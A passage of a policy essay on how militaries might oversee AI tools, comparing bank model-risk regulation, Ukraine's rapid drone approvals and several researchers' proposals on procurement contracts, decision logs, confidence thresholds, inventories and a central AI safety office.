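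The record of these rules is harder to judge than the Navy's, because nobody can count the losses that a good validator prevented. Inventories have become common practice, and the main principles have lasted 15 years. But the regulators have also relaxed their approach. Under the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also withdrew several older documents, including 1997 advice on credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

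The new guidance leaves out generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. They also fit validation badly, because it starts from a clear statement of what a model is for and these tools have many purposes. Xiao (2026), in *Model risk in the age of generative AI*, describes banks racing to understand the risks of such tools.

In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for such tools, which it now calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. OCC (2026) suggests basing controls on the consequences of a tool's failure instead of how technically sophisticated it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts documents. Software that ranks targets would also face stricter review under this principle.

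The framework is weaker on combinations of AI tools. It does not require banks to add up their AI risks, because the OCC regards AI as changing risks banks already manage, such as credit losses. That approach is reasonable for a single tool, but the framework no longer explicitly asks banks to assess combinations, just as they are adopting agents that can act on one another's output. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

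PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners have nevertheless begun raising AI in routine examinations. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). But recent policies make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, and the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap them, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

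The bank method would be harder to apply in the military. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, so it can compare predictions with results, which armed forces often cannot do. Outside examiners also inspect banks routinely, whereas GAO audits the Pentagon's AI only occasionally and nobody outside the department regularly inspects its models. An inventory of models and what they depend on would be the easiest part to copy, because it requires no agreement on how to measure success.

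### Two weeks to approve a drone

Both schemes take time, and delays in war can be deadly. Steckler points out that American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan urgently requested vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs, and that hundreds of soldiers and marines died because the vehicles were delayed by several years. Anyone who proposes a safety office with the power to stop adoption also has to count the deaths that delay can cause.

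Ukraine has gone furthest in speeding up approval. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system, and it can now do so in as little as two weeks. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his unit did not worry about receiving equipment that might fail, because "if something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

This approach can also be a better test, because testers on a range can only prepare for the conditions they have thought of, while an enemy keeps changing its jamming. The American Switchblade drone performed poorly in Ukraine because its early testing had not prepared it for the electronic warfare there. Long testing does not guarantee a good result. The US Navy's Fire Scout, a pilotless helicopter, first flew in 2013 and spent six years in development and assessment before the Navy cleared it for operations. A series of accidents grounded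 the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy gave up on it in 2024.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published in the US Army War College's journal, Ruzic (2026) makes the broadest case for speed. The paper compares three ways of buying military AI and treats Ukraine's as a separate wartime system.

| System | What it favours | What it gives up | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Legality, reliability and technical quality | Speed and cheap mass production, since programmes typically take five to ten years | US and NATO buying rules |
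| Russian | Quick upgrades based on combat, and production in large numbers | Reliability and ethical review | Strike data on one weapon, the Lancet drone |
| Chinese | Advanced technology and speed, using civilian industry | Democratic accountability | Inference from public signs, because outsiders cannot see the process |
| Ukrainian | Getting commercial technology into combat within days or weeks | Normal regulation, which the public accepts losing because the country's survival is at stake | Combat experience since 2022 |

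A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000 and can destroy equipment worth millions. Trackers had recorded about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024. The manufacturer makes changes within weeks of hearing about a problem, and Ruzic argues that US forces will lose their technical advantage if they cannot adapt as fast.

The evidence is stronger for drones than for AI in general. The Lancet drone's 77.7% hit rate is a Russian claim, and the evidence for the Chinese case is indirect. Ruzic also concludes that a country at peace could not reproduce Ukraine's whole system, though it could copy some methods, such as sending engineers to work beside troops.

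Ruzic proposes five reforms for the United States: test sites in allied countries at war, permanent fast-track buying, contracts that pay for results, small research reserves in large programmes, and a measure called cost per effect. The test sites would have ethics boards that decide within 72 hours. Cost per effect divides what a system costs by what it achieves in battle. By Ruzic's arithmetic, a $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that destroys one.

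This measure would help a buyer choose between weapons, but it could mislead a buyer of targeting software. If an old database listed a school as a barracks, a missile that destroyed the school would count as a successful effect unless somebody checked afterwards.

Ukraine can drop equipment that fails because most of its small drones cost less than $1,000, the person flying each one can usually tell whether it is working, and the unit has others to use instead. Steckler thinks the approach suits cheap systems that people operate, but that fully autonomous ones need much more checking because their failures would be more serious.

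Shared software meets few of these conditions. Suppose, using invented figures, that a unit tries 200 drones of a new type at $1,000 each. If the design is useless, the unit finds out in a few days and has wasted $200,000. Now suppose a command that processes 1,000 targets a day installs a new version of its ranking model, which makes one extra mistake in every 100 targets. The ten extra errors a day would be spread across many screens, so people might not notice them, and after a month there would be 300.

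Stopping is harder too. When the Pentagon decided to remove the language model Claude from its systems, it allowed itself 180 days.

### What current proposals would give an owner

Several researchers have proposed ways to adopt AI quickly without losing control of it. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) propose assigning responsibility when a government buys a tool. The contract determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who answers for which failures. They want governments to write their commitments on responsible AI into requirements before inviting bids, and to publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. They also want governments to keep enough expertise to test suppliers' claims.

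In an essay for SIPRI, Goussac points out that letting individual units buy AI cuts red tape but may mean that officials who understand AI never review the purchase.

A good contract gives the buyer information about a product and the authority to demand changes. It could require the supplier to give notice before replacing a model, allow tests after the contract is awarded, hand over logs and let other firms' products connect. Data rights also matter. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon often cannot use data from its own operations to train AI. But contracts usually cover one product each, so somebody still has to compare them. The SIPRI report leaves out AI for support work such as logistics and health care, so it would not cover a general office assistant that staff begin using for intelligence summaries.

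Kreps focuses on what happens after the purchase. She proposes recording the time, model version, confidence threshold and supporting evidence for every AI-assisted recommendation. If that evidence included the age of the data, an investigator could trace a wrongly listed school back to the old database entry. This would take fewer resources than testing every tool, but it only works if someone sets one format for everybody.

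Her proposal for common confidence thresholds is riskier. High-confidence identifications might authorise immediate action, medium ones would go to a person, and low ones would require more information. But a 90% score can be less reliable from one system than from another. Suppose two systems each identify 1,000 objects with 90% confidence, and the first is right 90% of the time but the second only 70%. The same rule would let through 100 mistakes from the first and 300 from the second. Someone would have to test whether the scores were comparable before applying a common threshold. Even a well-calibrated image model could give a high score to a building that matched the target list when the list itself was wrong.

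Kreps would also use joint exercises to give several units the same inputs and compare their decisions. This would test people and software together, which few current checks do. Her proposals would give an owner much better information, but not the authority or money to act on it.

Kane and Chaudhry would make AI staffing, computing, data and testing one of the Pentagon's priority projects. One accountable person from the responsible AI office would lead it and control a budget. The technology chief would review progress every month by counting results such as engineers hired, computing power delivered and data rights secured. If the project had not moved enough money within two years, the defence secretary would ask Congress for more.

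This leader would be responsible for the Pentagon's ability to test AI, but would have no clear power to switch off a tool already in use. The project would get access to the Barrier Removal Board, but that board's job is to speed up AI. Kane and Chaudhry would speed up security approvals for frequently updated models, but would still require a separate test before use to check that each model works, and nobody could waive it to save time. Universities and federally funded research centres would do some of that testing and repeat it for each new version. The Pentagon would find it harder to cut outside testers, but they too would need someone inside the Pentagon who had to act on their findings.

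Creating an office on paper is easier than making it work. Kane and Chaudhry reported in August 2026 that the Pentagon had set up none of the three AI bodies in the defence act for fiscal 2026, although the deadlines had passed. They also found that the Pentagon's operational test office had dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list.

Steckler focuses more on which barriers to keep. For cheap tools that do one narrow job, tests by the soldiers who use them may be enough. Complex systems would still need formal testing, and all new systems would have to meet minimum standards for technical maturity and for working with other equipment. One of Steckler's examples of rushed equipment is the US B-29 bomber, which entered production during the Second World War before testing was complete. More of the aircraft were lost to engine trouble than to enemy fire.

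Steckler also wants anonymous channels for reporting tools that do not work, which would bring in information that people now withhold to protect their careers. A central office would need to read the reports and compare them across units, because one unit's complaint might look like a local problem.

Public inventories would mainly help outsiders, who cannot press for changes to tools they do not know about. But existing inventories list each tool separately. A more useful list would record, as the banks do, which models and databases each tool relies on and which other tools use its output. The military could classify the details and publish totals. With such a list, officials would have known much sooner where Claude was in use.

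### What to centralise

Some jobs need a central office because no single unit can do them. If every command designs its own log, investigators cannot follow an error from one command to another. A single command may put an odd mistake down to bad luck when 20 similar reports from across the organisation would point to a faulty model version. Only someone who can see all the reports can notice this, so incident records belong in one place. The veterans' hospitals had a central reporting system, but it had no category for AI, so the office also has to control the questions on the form.

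Testing AI tools in combination requires a central owner because no single programme has a reason to pay for it. Testing every combination would be impossible, since 40 tools form 780 pairs, not counting larger groups. A central office could start with combinations of tools that share a model or database and contribute to decisions that could kill people, then add combinations that have already caused trouble.

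Local units are better at choosing tools for their own work and at discovering that a tool is useless in rain or takes longer than doing the job by hand. They can also stop using a tool quickly. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship captain delayed an AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler presents this as a sign that crews had too little training and guidance. But the captain's power to refuse a change in the middle of a fight, when the captain was the one at risk, was also a useful safeguard. A central office that forced every ship to install every update at once would remove it.

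The best arrangement would let a local commander stop using a tool without asking permission, as long as the commander reported it and headquarters acted on the report, which the Army failed to do with its Shadow drones. The central office should be able to suspend a shared model or database for everyone. Central control of the F-35 through a joint office has brought quick safety checks across the fleet, but also long delays.

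Too much central control would bring back shadow use. If a unit has to wait months for permission to try a harmless planning tool, some of its members will use an unapproved one, and the office will know less than before. The Navy dealt with this by keeping its safety programme narrow and the rules within it strict. An AI office could likewise limit its veto to tools that contribute to a few serious harms and leave other choices to units, as long as they list what they use.

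A single owner would also need its own budget. If it had to ask the services to pay for joint tests, each service would have good reasons to test its own tools first.
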